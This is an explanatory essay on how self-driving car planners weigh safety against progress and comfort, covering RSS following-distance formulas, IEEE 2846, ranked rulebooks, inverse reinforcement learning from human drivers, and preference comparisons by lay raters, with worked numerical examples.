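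Take two cars at 20 m/s (72 km/h), with a reaction time of 0.5 s, an acceleration of 2 m/s², lead-car braking of 8 m/s² and own braking of 4 m/s²:

- distance covered while reacting: 20 × 0.5 = 10 m
- extra distance from accelerating: ½ × 2 × 0.5² = 0.25 m
- braking distance from the new speed of 21 m/s: 21² ÷ 8 = 55.1 m
- braking distance of the car in front: 20² ÷ 16 = 25 m

The safe gap is 10 + 0.25 + 55.1 − 25, or about 40.4 m. If the car must instead brake at 6 m/s², its own braking distance falls to 36.75 m and the safe gap falls to 22 m.

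Both gaps satisfy the formula. If every car is 5 m long, a lane moving at 20 m/s carries about 1,590 cars an hour with the first gap and about 2,670 with the second. But cars that follow at 22 m have to brake harder in an emergency, which is rougher on passengers and gives the driver behind them less time to react. The formal rule's assumptions therefore still contain the trade-off between progress, comfort and caution.

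Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues describe a trade-off in setting b_lead. If it is infinite, the car has to treat everything ahead as standing still. In their example this requires a gap of 65.4 m, and they note that traffic couldn't flow normally. If b_lead is too low, a driver ahead who brakes harder than expected breaks the guarantee. They wanted regulators to choose the values. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* (2020) describes the parameters as setting a "culturally sensitive balance between safety and usefulness", which developers can tune to local expectations.

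When the gap becomes unsafe, the car must react within ρ and then brake at b_own or harder until the gap is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues proved by induction that, given the assumptions, a car that always does this never hits the car in front. The car can also calculate its response to each nearby vehicle separately and follow the strictest, which keeps the calculation manageable in traffic. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) used KeYmaera X, a program for checking proofs about moving systems, to confirm that the rule prevents collisions in the lengthwise direction.

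*Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019) objects that the equations need values that vary and that the car can't measure exactly, and that picking a "worst" case that is only probably the worst "simply buries the problem". If a car's following distance assumes braking at 6 m/s² but its worn tyres allow only 4, it follows at 22 m when it needs 40.4 m. Choosing lower braking values for safety makes the gaps longer, which brings back the trade-off.

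Some developers now take the values for RSS from recorded traffic. *SafeCast* (2025), a system that forecasts how other vehicles will move, builds RSS into its training. It infers limits on braking and acceleration from vehicles' recorded movements, partly to avoid excessive caution. Its reaction time for highways is 0.8 s. In the example where the car's own braking is 4 m/s², changing only the reaction time to 0.8 s would lengthen the gap from 40.4 m to 50 m.

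### What IEEE 2846 standardizes

IEEE, the international engineering association, published a standard on these assumptions, IEEE 2846, in April 2022. For a set of driving scenarios, it lists the minimum assumptions about other road users' reasonably foreseeable behaviour that developers have to consider in their safety models. According to IEEE's *Overview of P2846* (2022), the assumptions concern how other road users move. IEEE says an amendment approved in 2025 adds scenarios with lane changes and more types of road user.

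The standard leaves the values to developers. In a companion document, IEEE (2024) recommends methods for identifying and validating them. Two companies could both consider how hard the lead car might brake, but if one assumed 8 m/s² and the other 6 m/s², they would follow at 40.4 m and 32 m, with everything else equal. The change from 22 m to 40.4 m came from the car's own braking, which the standard doesn't cover because it is about other road users. IEEE also excludes errors of perception and prediction, and states that the standard doesn't guarantee safety.

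### Small breaches of high rules

A strict order has a serious weakness because the slightest breach of a high rule outweighs any breach of a lower one. If avoiding collision risk comes first and even a tiny risk counts, a safely parked car should never leave its space, because every trip carries some risk.

Wongpiromsarn's March 2026 paper works through a less extreme case. A car is driving at 15 m/s towards pedestrians on the pavement, 25 m ahead. The rules rank avoiding collisions first and lane keeping second, with traffic flow and comfort below them. In the example, which uses illustrative probabilities, slowing down makes it more likely that someone steps out, because pedestrians may think the car is giving way.

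| What the car does | Chance that someone steps out | Impact speed if so | Best choice if the developers tolerate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Keeps its speed and lane | 0.1% | 15 m/s | A 0.1% chance of a collision |
| Brakes gently | 1% | About 13 m/s | An impact at 13 m/s but not at 15 |
| Brakes hard to a stop | 2% | No impact | No collision and no lane departure |
| Keeps its speed but moves 1 m out of its lane | 0.1% | No impact | No collision, but 1 m out of lane |

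(In the first three rows, the developers tolerate no departure from the lane.)

If the rules allow no tolerance, the car makes an emergency stop whenever it meets such a group, because lane keeping outranks comfort and going even one metre outside the lane counts as a breach. Most passengers would surely prefer the car to leave its lane by a metre. Gentle braking lowers the impact speed but makes a collision ten times as likely, so the expected violation score, which is based on speed squared, is almost eight times as high as for carrying on.

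Wongpiromsarn's repair is to give each rule a threshold. The developers choose how to measure the risk of breaking a rule, for example by its average or its worst case, and the rule counts only the excess over the threshold:

excess = max(risk − threshold, 0)

If two trajectories are within the threshold, the next rule decides between them. Each of the four options in the table is best under some setting, and Wongpiromsarn concludes that no trajectory is best in general.

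The thresholds stop the car from braking for every pedestrian, but they bring back the judgment that ranking was supposed to avoid. Whoever sets the limit at 0.1% has decided how much collision risk is acceptable for the sake of comfort and progress. For a real car, 0.1% would be far too lax, since a taxi may pass a thousand groups of pedestrians within days. A threshold also ignores differences in risk below the limit, which a weighted sum with a large crash penalty would take into account. If two trajectories have collision risks of 0.09% and 0.0001%, the car can choose the first, which is 900 times as dangerous, for the slightest gain in comfort.

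Researchers are now extending the method from comparing a few trajectories to searching for the best one. Wongpiromsarn (2026), in *Risk-Aware Optimal Control with Rulebooks*, presented an algorithm that applies the rules in order of priority, discards options that can't be best and calculates how far from optimal its answer could be. It needs a known limit on how quickly each risk changes between options. The tests included a simulated highway merge with rules on collisions, forcing the car behind to brake, following distance and comfort.

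### Too many possible orders

Three rules have 6 possible strict orders, and four rules have 24. The 19 rules that Chang and colleagues collected have about 10¹⁷, and they put the number at more than 10³⁵ if an order may also contain ties and unranked pairs. Nobody can review all of these one by one, or explain why the chosen order is better than similar ones.

Chang and colleagues therefore sort the rules into seven groups, such as safety-critical rules, road compliance and passenger comfort, and rank the groups. Seven groups still have 5,040 possible strict orders, but people can debate whether road compliance should come before comfort. *Rule-based Evaluation and Optimal Control for Autonomous Driving* (2021) had already proposed classes of equally important rules in a strict order. If two trajectories both break rules in the same top class, the one with the smaller maximum violation score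 ranks higher. Developers then need a common scale for, say, metres outside the lane and seconds of speeding, and choosing that scale amounts to choosing weights.

Groups of rules are also easier to reorder for special situations. An ambulance on duty might rank progress above road compliance, and a car with weak brakes might move precautionary rules up. Chang and colleagues found that a separate order for each scene fits public judgments somewhat better than one order for all scenes. But the software then has to recognize the situation it is in, and Waymo's cars got this wrong in the school bus recall.

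The order also matters less than it seems if the wording of a rule can change the result. When Chang and colleagues checked only whether the centre of the car, rather than the whole car, was on the correct side of the road, 69 of the rulebook's preferences between trajectories reversed. Changing how they sorted nearby vehicles into front, left and right altered only 23 preferences but changed the deciding rule in 251 comparisons. This weakens the claim that a rulebook explains the car's behaviour, because a small technical edit can change the reason given for a choice without changing the choice.

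Engineers can also use rulebooks to test planners that don't use them. Chang and colleagues searched simulated scenes for failures by two planners, one hand-written and one trained by reinforcement learning. In near-accidents without pedestrians or cyclists, the hand-written planner broke at least one rule in 99.3% of runs and the learned one in 96.5%. The planners differed more on a score from 0 to 1 that weights the rules by priority. The hand-written planner averaged 0.47 and the learned one 0.25, so the hand-written planner was breaking more rules, or more important ones.

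## The case for learning from how people drive

Weights and ranked rules both require someone to write down what good driving is. Tesla's Ashok Elluswamy thinks developers should mostly avoid doing this. In the October 2025 talk that used the puddle as an example, Elluswamy said Tesla used to build its software in separate stages, which were easier to debug, but gave this up because "codifying human values is really difficult". In a post on X, reproduced in *A Debate About the Soul of Autonomous Driving*, Elluswamy wrote that it is "easier to learn them from data". Teslarati reports a stronger claim from the post, that robots trained on data from people pick up values in line with people's own.

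Elluswamy pointed out that the right amount of braking is very different at low and high speeds and varies from one situation to the next, so a single weight on discomfort isn't enough. In another clip from the talk, a Tesla waited for the last of a group of chickens to cross the road, although there was no risk of a collision. In a separate clip, a Tesla reversed and drove around some geese that were standing still. The complete rulebook that Censi and colleagues imagined would have had a rule against scaring farm animals, but it would also have needed a rule for getting past geese that stay where they are.

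Another advantage of recorded driving over a developer's guess is that the drivers bore the risk of their own choices. Somebody who goes around a puddle to save a few seconds risks injury and damage to their own car, while a developer choosing a value for w risks neither. Other road users also know roughly what to expect from human drivers, so a car that drives like one is easier to predict.

### Copying actions and inferring costs

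*A Survey of Deep RL and IL for Autonomous Driving Policy Learning* (Zhu and Zhao, 2021) describes the two main ways developers learn from demonstrations, which are recordings of people driving. Behaviour cloning trains a network to output the action the driver took in the same situation, typically by minimizing the squared difference between the network's action and the driver's. Inverse reinforcement learning infers the cost function that best explains the recorded driving, and a planner can then use that function to choose trajectories.

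Cloning is simpler, but small errors compound. If a cloned network drifts half a metre towards the kerb, it is in a position good drivers are seldom in, so it has few examples of how to recover, and its next error may take it further. Elluswamy similarly described how a network trained on a lot of driver data can look excellent when developers score it against recordings and still not drive well.

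A cost function carries over to unfamiliar positions more easily than cloning does, because a penalty for being close to the kerb still applies in positions the training data doesn't cover. If the function is a weighted sum, people can also read it. Tesla's end-to-end network is nearer to cloning, since it has no separate cost function to inspect.

### From drivers' choices to a weight

Much of the work on driving uses the maximum-entropy model, which Ziebart and colleagues introduced in 2008. It assumes that people usually choose a low-cost trajectory, but not always:

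probability of a trajectory = exp(−its cost) ÷ the sum of exp(−cost) over all available trajectories

Each extra unit of cost makes a trajectory about 2.72 times less likely relative to the others. The name "maximum entropy" comes from information theory. Of all the probability distributions that match the drivers' average behaviour, this one has the highest entropy, meaning it assumes the least about everything else.

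In the puddle example, staying in lane costs 9 and crossing the line costs 0.5 + 3w. Suppose that 80% of recorded drivers cross. The odds are then 4 to 1, and the difference in cost must equal the natural logarithm of 4:

9 − (0.5 + 3w) = 1.39, so w ≈ 2.37

Real scenes have many possible trajectories and several unknown weights, so software has to find the weights step by step. *Driving with Style* (Rosbach, James and colleagues, 2019), a study from Volkswagen, gives the rule for each step. Each weight applies to a feature, which is one measured quantity, such as jerk or time on the wrong side of the road. The software raises the weight if the model's trajectories contain more of that feature on average than the drivers' trajectories do, and lowers the weight if they contain less.

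The drivers at the puddle spend 0.8 × 3 = 2.4 seconds on the wrong side on average. The software can start with w at 1 and add the difference between the two averages each time:

| w | Share of crossings the model predicts | Model's average seconds on the wrong side | Excess over the drivers' 2.4 | Next w |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1.00 | 99.6% | 2.99 | +0.59 | 1.59 |
| 1.59 | 97.7% | 2.93 | +0.53 | 2.12 |
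| 2.12 | 89.5% | 2.69 | +0.29 | 2.40 |
| 2.40 | 78.4% | 2.35 | −0.05 | 2.36 |

The averages match when w reaches about 2.37, and the weight stops changing.

This answer depends on an assumption about how consistent drivers are. Multiplying every weight by ten doesn't change which trajectory has the lowest cost, but it makes the model's drivers choose that trajectory far more reliably. If drivers are twice as sensitive to cost as in the formula, the same 80% implies that w is 2.60. Developers can't distinguish the two cases using one puddle. A shallower puddle, where staying has a cost of only 5, would help, because about 7% of drivers would cross there in the first case and about 0.1% in the second. Developers therefore need recordings from varied scenes, not just more recordings from similar ones.

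### Learned weights against hand-tuned ones

Rosbach and colleagues tested whether learning from human driving produces better weights than an expert's hand-tuning. Their planner compared about 4,000 trajectories at a time, using a weighted sum of 12 features such as acceleration, jerk and distance from the lane centre. They measured how far its chosen trajectory was from the path a human had driven. Starting from random weights, learning cut the average distance by 73% on a straight section and 43% on a curvy one. Starting from weights tuned by a motion-planning expert, it cut the distance by 22% on the straight section and 4% on the curvy one.

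Learning did better than the expert, though barely on curves. The comparison favoured learning, because the expert had tuned one set of weights for general driving while the software learned a separate set for each type of road. It also scored closeness to a human's path, which measures imitation, and the expert may have been aiming at something else. Rosbach and colleagues recorded static surroundings and switched off the detection of other road users, so the weights did not account for traffic.

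The 2019 study is now dated, as is the 2015 work by Kuderer, Gulati and Burgard, who learned individual drivers' styles from highway driving. In *Conditional Predictive Behavior Planning with Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Human-like Autonomous Driving* (2022), Huang, Liu and colleagues object that such studies ignored other vehicles or used very simple predictions of them, such as constant speed. Their planner used a network to predict how other vehicles would respond to each candidate trajectory. The planner learned seven weights from scenes in Waymo's public dataset, and they tested it on 2,246 cases.

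The human's choice was among the planner's three highest-scoring candidates in 69.9% of cases. Weights tuned by a human expert matched people's choices less well. A neural network without readable weights managed 68.6%, so in this test the planner's seven weights, which anybody can inspect, did as well as the network. That is encouraging for people who want both learned values and accountability. But Huang and colleagues only compared choices with recordings and never let the planner drive, even in simulation, and they left safety-critical situations to future work.

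One worry is that drivers look after themselves, so a cost function learned from them would make a car drive selfishly too. In *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018) looked for evidence of courtesy, which they defined as a penalty for any extra cost that a car imposes on another driver. They used 153 left lane changes recorded by cameras on Interstate 80 in California. They learned two cost functions from 100 of these, one with the courtesy term and one without, and used both to plan the other 53.

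The courteous version came much closer to the drivers' actual paths and left a bigger gap for the car behind. This suggests that the drivers cared about the person they were merging in front of. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a bigger gap also protects the driver who merges, and the safety term in the selfish version may have been too crude to capture that.

### Motional's cars in Las Vegas

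Motional has used inverse reinforcement learning to drive on public roads. *Driving in Real Life with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Phan-Minh, Howington and colleagues, 2022) describes its planner, DriveIRL. Hand-written code proposes 50 to 150 trajectories, a safety filter removes the dangerous ones, and a small network scores the rest by how closely they match what a skilled driver would do. The network learned from 182,032 recorded scenes, about 556 hours of driving.

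The filter resembles Mobileye's safe-gap rule but is simpler. It assumes that other vehicles brake at 3.5 m/s², while the car follows the proposed trajectory for one second and then brakes at 2.5 m/s². If the gap to the vehicle ahead would fall below 1.5 m, the filter discards the trajectory. In 3,000 simulated scenes, it lowered the collision rate from 0.003 to 0.001 and the tailgating rate from 0.017 to 0.006, but slightly reduced comfort and progress.

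On the Las Vegas Strip, the car without the filter drove itself for 8.8 miles of an 11-mile route, and the safety driver took over twice because of undesired behaviour. With the filter, it drove itself for 6.9 of 8.5 miles, and the driver took over only where the test rules required it, such as at construction zones. Fewer than 20 miles of driving can't establish that a planner is safe, but the tests show that a cost function learned from people can handle dense traffic with a safety rule that wasn't learned from drivers.

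### What engineers still choose

Developers who learn weights from drivers still choose the features those weights apply to. When Phan-Minh and colleagues removed time-to-collision from the features, the collision rate in simulation rose from 0.001 to 0.055. The network learned from the same recordings, in which drivers were presumably watching the gap closely, but the remaining features represented that gap less well.

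The list of candidate trajectories matters just as much. Huang and colleagues generated only trajectories with target speeds between zero and the speed limit, so their planner couldn't learn to speed however often people did it. That restriction may be sensible, but the researchers chose it. Phan-Minh and colleagues wanted DriveIRL to learn to follow traffic within a lane, so they removed recordings in which the driver changed lanes or strayed far from the lane. They would probably have removed a recording of a driver swinging into the oncoming lane to avoid a puddle, along with any evidence it contained about w.

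The developers also changed what counted as the right answer. DriveIRL learns to prefer the candidate path closest to the human's, but they first discarded candidates that looked unsafe. When they skipped this step, the collision rate rose to 0.036. The human driver hadn't collided with anything, but the candidate closest to a safe human path is not always safe itself.

One attraction of an end-to-end network is that engineers don't have to write its features by hand, but the network must then learn which parts of its input matter. Elluswamy put 30 seconds of sensor data at about two billion tokens (small units of input), which the network must reduce to two, the next steering and acceleration. In that much data, many things will coincide with braking without being a reason to brake, and Elluswamy warned about such spurious correlations.

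### Many values behind one habit

Rosbach and colleagues note that many reward functions can lead to the same best way of driving. For example, a function that gives every trajectory a reward of zero makes all driving equally good, so no recording can contradict it. The maximum-entropy model excludes this function because, with it, the model would predict that people drive at random. But the model can't separate considerations that always occur together, and adding a new term can shift a great deal of weight between terms.

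The courtesy study fitted two cost functions, one with a courtesy term and one without, to the same drivers making the same lane changes. Both functions fix the weight on reaching the target lane at 1. Adding courtesy reduced the weight on keeping close to the speed limit from 20,800 to 196 and raised the weight on jerk from 580 to 67,000. If the weights are taken as a measure of what those drivers valued, the two functions differ by a factor of about a hundred on both speed and jerk.

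The learned w of 2.37 is ambiguous in a more dangerous way. It is the penalty for breaking the rule plus the chance of a head-on crash times the penalty for that crash. On a clear road, where the chance was one in a billion per second, drivers might have a penalty of 1.37 for breaking the rule and a billion for the crash, or 2.37 for breaking the rule and zero for the crash. Both pairs produce the same driving there. Just before a blind hilltop, where the chance is one in a million per second, the first pair raises w to about 1,001 and the car stays in its lane, while the second leaves w at 2.37 and the car pulls out.

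Recordings from hilltops would expose the second pair, but they wouldn't determine the cost of a crash. Suppose 10,000 drivers reach a puddle just before such a hilltop and none crosses. The true share of drivers who would cross could still be as high as about 3 in 10,000, which only requires w to be above 5.5. The crash must then cost at least 3.2 million units, or about 37 days of delay. The earlier example used a billion units, or about 32 years. The recordings are equally consistent with both figures, because drivers would cross too rarely in either case to show the difference.

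Scenes with intermediate risks would narrow the range, but only if the developers could estimate those risks accurately and knew what the drivers believed. Someone who wrongly thinks the road ahead is clear behaves just like someone who doesn't mind a crash, so a method that treats every choice as a preference will record the first driver's mistake as indifference to crashing.

Recordings of crashes are little help. Tomov, Lee and colleagues (2025) point out in *TreeIRL*, a later paper from Motional, that safety-critical cases are rare both on the road and in training data. And drivers who crash have usually made an error, so the crash doesn't reveal what they would have given up to avoid it. Human driving shows how people weigh jolts, gaps and short delays, which they trade off constantly, but it is much less informative about how much weight to give a death.

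### Whose driving counts

The human data in these studies rarely represents how the general public drives. Motional used a skilled driver in its own vehicle. Huang and colleagues learned the weights only from the self-driving car in each Waymo scene, because those recordings "do not contain aggressive and unsafe behaviors". A trained operator or the car's own software may have been driving, so it is doubtful whether the weights describe the public at all.

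Tesla has to select data on a larger scale. Its fleet produces the equivalent of 500 years of driving every day, according to Teslarati, and Elluswamy said the company could never store it all. A random sample would be mostly dull highway driving, so Tesla uses automatic triggers to pick out rare situations and, in Elluswamy's words, data of "the right quality". When two drivers handle the same puddle differently, someone has to decide whose driving has that quality.

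This choice directly affects the weight. Suppose 80 of every 100 drivers cross the line, and a company that thinks crossing looks careless throws out three quarters of those recordings. That leaves 20 drivers who crossed and 20 who stayed, and w rises from 2.37 to 2.83. Nobody set the new weight by hand, and the company could still truthfully say that it had learned its values from people.

One reasonable defence of learning from good drivers is that recognizing them may be easier than writing down what makes them good. A driving examiner can pass a learner without being able to say how much delay a given reduction in risk is worth. But this defence depends partly on the judgment of whoever selects the drivers, so a company that relies on it should be able to explain its selection. The clearest example is habitual speeders, whose driving a developer has to keep in the data, drop or correct.

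Sun and colleagues, who had reason to favour inverse reinforcement learning, warned that it may produce a good model of human drivers that is still not what a car should optimize. They suggested that designers might make cars more courteous than people, especially when no passengers are on board. Passengers may not want a car to drive the way they do either. On this view, a learned weight is a useful starting point, but someone still has to decide how far to depart from it.

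### Adding an explicit penalty for crashes

Researchers at Waymo and Google tested how far imitation gets without any stated objection to crashing. Lu, Fu and colleagues (2022), in *Imitation Is Not Enough*, used more than 100,000 miles of expert driving in San Francisco, cut into 10-second segments. They ranked the segments by how likely one of Waymo's own planners was to have a collision or near miss in each, and compared four ways of training a network:

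- behaviour cloning;
- imitation in simulation, where the network drives and learns to match people's driving over time;
- reinforcement learning from a written reward alone;
- a combination of cloning and the written reward.

The reward is zero while the car stays at least a metre from other vehicles and the edge of the road, and it falls steadily as the car gets closer. It has no terms for comfort, courtesy or traffic law, which the combined method was meant to learn from people.

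In the results below, a segment counts as a failure if it includes at least one collision or departure from the road. All four networks trained on the hardest tenth of the segments.

| Training method | Failures in the hardest 1% | Failures in all segments | Distance covered, compared with the human |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Behaviour cloning | 5.79% | 3.64% | 98.1% |
| Imitation in simulation | 4.21% | 2.45% | 96.6% |
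| Written reward alone | 4.33% | 5.60% | 71.1% |
| Cloning plus written reward | 2.59% | 2.81% | 87.6% |

In the hardest segments, the combination cut failures by 38% compared with the better of the two imitation methods. Lu and colleagues suggest that imitation alone is insensitive to small collisions during otherwise realistic driving. A trajectory that clips a parked car is only a few centimetres away from a good one, so the two score almost the same on similarity to human driving.

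Across all segments, the advantage disappeared. Imitation in simulation failed slightly less often than the combination, though the gap was about as large as the variation between training runs, and it covered about 9 percentage points more distance. The written reward alone did worst, which supports Elluswamy's side of the argument. The network trained on it swerved and accelerated abruptly, and in one scene it slowed in the middle of a junction and another vehicle hit it from behind.

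Some of these failures are artefacts of the simulation. The other vehicles replayed their recorded movements and couldn't react, so a car that drove more slowly than the original driver might be hit by traffic that would have braked in reality. Lu and colleagues examined 40 failures of the combined method and found 15 of this kind, compared with 6 of 40 for imitation in simulation. But the reward included nothing about lanes, and in 7 of the combined method's 40 failures the car moved into a lane where it shouldn't have been, compared with none for imitation in simulation.

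The combined method also needs a number that sets how much imitation counts relative to the reward. Lu and colleagues chose it by trial and error, which they list among the method's limitations. Adding a small reward for progress made the car move more with little loss of safety, but a large one made the driving worse. Engineers make these same adjustments to a hand-designed cost function, and the combined method adds human driving as another term.

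Later systems have kept this mixture but divided the work differently. Tomov and colleagues replaced DriveIRL's fixed list of candidates with a search that tries many sequences of actions in a model of the next few seconds and concentrates on the promising ones. A network trained on 1,360 hours of expert driving then picks the most human-like result. Roughly, the search handles safety and progress, and the learned score handles comfort. Once the search finds that the car should slow down, the score learned from people's driving determines how abruptly it does so. The planner drove more than 500 miles around Las Vegas and had the best overall results of the planners Motional compared. Like DriveIRL, it was built for following a lane and the traffic in it, so it does not address the puddle example.

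Other developers rely much less on recordings. Gigaflow trains simulated cars among copies of themselves, as Rowe and colleagues did. Tomov and colleagues say it beat the best earlier results on several benchmarks. Learning from human recordings is evidently not the only way to produce competent driving, although engineers wrote the rewards in both cases.

Elluswamy's talk also leaves room for rewards that developers write. Tesla has built a neural network that generates realistic camera video in response to the car's actions, and Elluswamy suggested using it for reinforcement learning. The car would drive for a long time, and the developers would check that it doesn't hit anything. This training needs a penalty for collisions, and Tesla would have to decide its size.

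## The case for asking ordinary people to judge

A recording of somebody driving around a puddle shows what that driver was willing to do, but not what the oncoming driver, who shared the risk, thought of it. Developers can learn what people think of such risks through preference comparisons, in which a person watches two trajectories through the same scene and judges which is better. That person can be a lay rater, a member of the public who judges driving without professional training in it. There is a good democratic argument for giving the public a say, because nearly everybody uses the roads and hardly anybody agreed to a particular company's trade-offs.

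Asking people to judge driving is also practical, because they can judge manoeuvres that they couldn't or wouldn't perform themselves. Sadigh, Dragan and colleagues (2017) point out in *Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions* that some driving, such as an aggressive manoeuvre, is hard to demonstrate, and that people also struggle to score a manoeuvre numerically. Sadigh's doctoral thesis, *Safe and Interactive Autonomy* (2017), contrasts rating a manoeuvre's safety from 1 to 10 with judging whether it is safer than another one. The comparison needs no scale, so raters don't have to agree on what a 7 means.

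Developers can also use a simulator to stage scenes that recordings almost never contain. A fleet could drive for years without having to choose between hitting a pedestrian and hitting a car, but the simulator can safely produce both outcomes in an afternoon. Developers can then change one detail, such as the distance to an oncoming car, and ask people to judge the scene again.

### From votes to a weight

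The usual way to turn comparisons into scores is the Bradley-Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. It gives every option a score and assumes that the share of people who prefer one option to another depends only on the gap between their scores:

share preferring A to B = exp(score of A) ÷ (exp(score of A) + exp(score of B))

If the scores are equal, people split evenly. With a gap of 1, 73% prefer the higher-scoring option, and with a gap of 2, 88% do. This is the same maximum-entropy formula used for drivers' choices, but with only two options. The sign is reversed because a score replaces the cost.

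Suppose 80% of raters think the car at the puddle should stay in its lane. The odds are 4 to 1, so crossing the line must cost more than staying by the natural logarithm of 4:

(0.5 + 3w) − 9 = 1.39, so w ≈ 3.30

A planner with this weight drives through the water, whereas one with the weight of 2.37 learned from drivers goes around it. The same people could produce both figures, one as raters and the other as drivers, since nobody watching a video at home is in a hurry. It's hard to say whether the lack of hurry makes raters more impartial than drivers or just less invested.

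The estimate of w is much less certain with few raters. If 80 out of 100 prefer staying, sampling error puts w between about 3.15 and 3.50. If 11 out of 14 do, the range is roughly 2.8 to 3.8. Its lower end is just under the threshold, so the developers couldn't be confident even about which way the car should go.

The scores also let developers predict preferences between options that nobody has compared directly. In a third trajectory, the car might stop at the water's edge and wait. If 80% of raters prefer staying in lane to crossing, and 80% prefer crossing to waiting, each preference has odds of 4 to 1. The model multiplies these to get 16 to 1, and so predicts that 94% would prefer staying to waiting. Developers can check this by asking raters to compare the two directly. If only 60% preferred staying, a single scale of better and worse would not describe these raters' preferences.

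The result of one vote doesn't show why people split. All the raters might share a w of 3.30 and find the choice fairly close, so that each would pick staying four times out of five. Or perhaps 80% would never cross and 20% always would. Both cases produce the same vote and the same fitted w, but in the second case the raters disagree about values, and the fitted w describes none of them. Showing each person several puddles would distinguish the two cases.

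### Choosing which questions to ask

Each comparison yields only one bit of information, according to *Active Preference-Based Gaussian Process Regression for Reward Learning* (2020), because the only possible answers are "A" and "B". Sadigh and colleagues therefore had the software choose its questions. It starts with many candidate sets of weights and looks for a pair of trajectories for which either answer would make a large share of the candidates unlikely. After each answer, it lowers the probability of the candidates that predicted the opposite answer and looks for the next pair.

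With one unknown weight, this is close to a guessing game in which each question halves the range. Suppose the developers know only that a rater's w is between 0 and 8. They can vary the depth of the puddle, which changes the cost of staying in lane:

| Cost of staying in lane | The rater prefers staying if w is above | Answer | Remaining range for w |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 12.5 | 4 | Cross | 0 to 4 |
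| 6.5 | 2 | Stay | 2 to 4 |
| 9.5 | 3 | Stay | 3 to 4 |
| 11 | 3.5 | Cross | 3 to 3.5 |

After four answers, the range is a sixteenth of its original width. The real method handles several weights at once and never rules a candidate out completely, because people make mistakes. It also constructs each pair of trajectories instead of picking from a list. In a driving simulation, Sadigh and colleagues found that it reached the right weights faster than methods that didn't choose their questions or didn't construct them.

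Questions that split the candidates evenly tend to offer two options that look almost equally good, and people are least reliable when choosing between such options. In the table's third question, a rater whose w is 3.30 compares a cost of 9.5 with a cost of 10.4. By the Bradley-Terry formula, that rater picks the higher-cost option 29% of the time.

*Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, including Sadigh, 2019) proved that the flaw goes further. The 2017 method gives its highest possible score to a question that shows the rater the same trajectory twice. It had worked in practice because its search usually settled on some other question before finding that one. The paper's replacement method scores a question by how unsure the software is about the answer, minus how unsure the rater would be. For two identical trajectories, both uncertainties are one bit, so the score is zero.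 The best question is one the rater finds easy but whose answer the software can't predict. In tests with a real robot, users found the new questions easier to answer.

Choosing questions also takes computing time. Bıyık and Sadigh (2018), in *Batch Active Preference-Based Learning of Reward Functions*, report that the original method needed 79 seconds per question in a driving simulator, a long wait for a rater. Preparing ten questions at a time cut this to about 5.5 seconds each. Ten people then answered 150 questions, from which the software learned weights for staying in lane, speed, heading and avoiding collisions. About 70 answers were enough to make the simulated car steer sensibly at a fixed speed.

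Most of the ten people had similar weights, but one preferred collisions to leaving the road. Another mistook some collisions for near misses and considered them acceptable for the sake of speed. The second person may simply have misread the scene, while the first seems to have had different priorities, at least in a simulator. If developers average the answers, both views affect how the car drives. If they exclude these two people, they are deciding whose judgment counts, much as they do when they choose skilled drivers to learn from.

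### The Reasonable Crowd

Motional ran a far larger study, *The Reasonable Crowd* (Helou, Dusi and colleagues, 2021). The researchers built 92 simulated traffic scenes and 576 ways of driving through them. They recruited 65 annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to pick the more reasonable driving in each pair of videos. The annotators made 40,560 judgments on 1,682 pairs, an average of 24 per pair.

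Helou and colleagues deliberately made the choices difficult. They used 14 rules from experts, covering collisions, clearance from people and vehicles, giving way, speeding and staying in the right place on the road. The car broke four rules on average, and it broke none in only about 4% of the trajectories.

The researchers used the Bradley-Terry model to score the trajectories in each scene, and treated the higher-scoring trajectory in each pair as the crowd's choice. They then tested how well several methods could predict that choice from the violation scores on the 14 rules. The logistic regression uses a weighted sum, like the puddle calculation but with 14 terms. The random forest takes a vote among many decision trees, which often predicts well but is hard to interpret. The rulebook came from experts who hadn't seen the annotators' answers. It left 118 pairs unranked, so the researchers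 used a small decision tree trained on the answers to rank those. They tested the trained methods on scenes that weren't used in training.

| Method | Matches the crowd's choice, all pairs | Pairs where more than 90% of annotators agreed | Pairs split 60–40 or closer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random forest | 82.3% | 93.3% | 60.9% |
| Logistic regression | 79.1% | 90.4% | 54.3% |
| Hand-made rulebook with decision tree | 78.4% | 86.8% | 57.4% |

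The median annotator matched the crowd's choice 84.1% of the time. That figure slightly flatters the annotators, because their own votes helped to determine the choice. Still, it suggests that a method with 80% accuracy is doing about as well as many individual people. (The random forest did worse than 61% of the annotators who had judged at least ten pairs.)

Annotators often agreed. In 763 of the 1,682 pairs, more than 90% chose the same video, and only 180 pairs split 60–40 or closer. On those 180, the logistic regression did little better than chance, and it's doubtful that the public had a preference. The training labels recorded only which trajectory scored higher, so a narrow preference counted as much as a unanimous one.

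The logistic regression and the rulebook finished within one percentage point of each other in accuracy, which is less than the variation between test runs. Weights fitted to 40,560 public judgments therefore predicted the public's choices about as well as a ranking that experts had written without those judgments. Defenders of engineers could fairly cite this in their favour. But overall accuracy counts every pair equally, and the individual cases are more interesting.

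### Where the crowd, the models and the experts disagreed

For one scene, 34 annotators compared a video of the car hitting a pedestrian with a video of it hitting another vehicle, and 29 preferred hitting the vehicle. The logistic regression and the random forest, both fitted to the crowd's answers, ranked hitting the pedestrian as better.

A likely reason is that such cases hardly affect the accuracy score. Only about 14% of the pairs included any collision, and few of those involved pedestrians, so the pairs provided little evidence about how bad it is to hit a person. Getting this pair wrong lowers accuracy by about 0.06 percentage points, as much as misjudging a trivial choice between two lane positions. The rulebook got it right because its writers had put collisions with people at the top. Helou and colleagues suggest giving collision pairs more influence in training, but somebody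 would have to decide how much. They consider it an open question how to combine expert and regulatory judgment with learned models in general.

The rulebook failed in a different scene. In one video the car passed much too close to a vehicle on its right, and in the other it strayed slightly onto the wrong side of the road. All 14 annotators preferred the second, but the rulebook favoured the first because it ranked staying on the correct side above clearance. Under a strict ranking, a slight breach of a higher rule outweighs a serious breach of a lower one, a weakness Wongpiromsarn later tried to fix with thresholds. Helou and colleagues suggest that the public's answers could set such a threshold.

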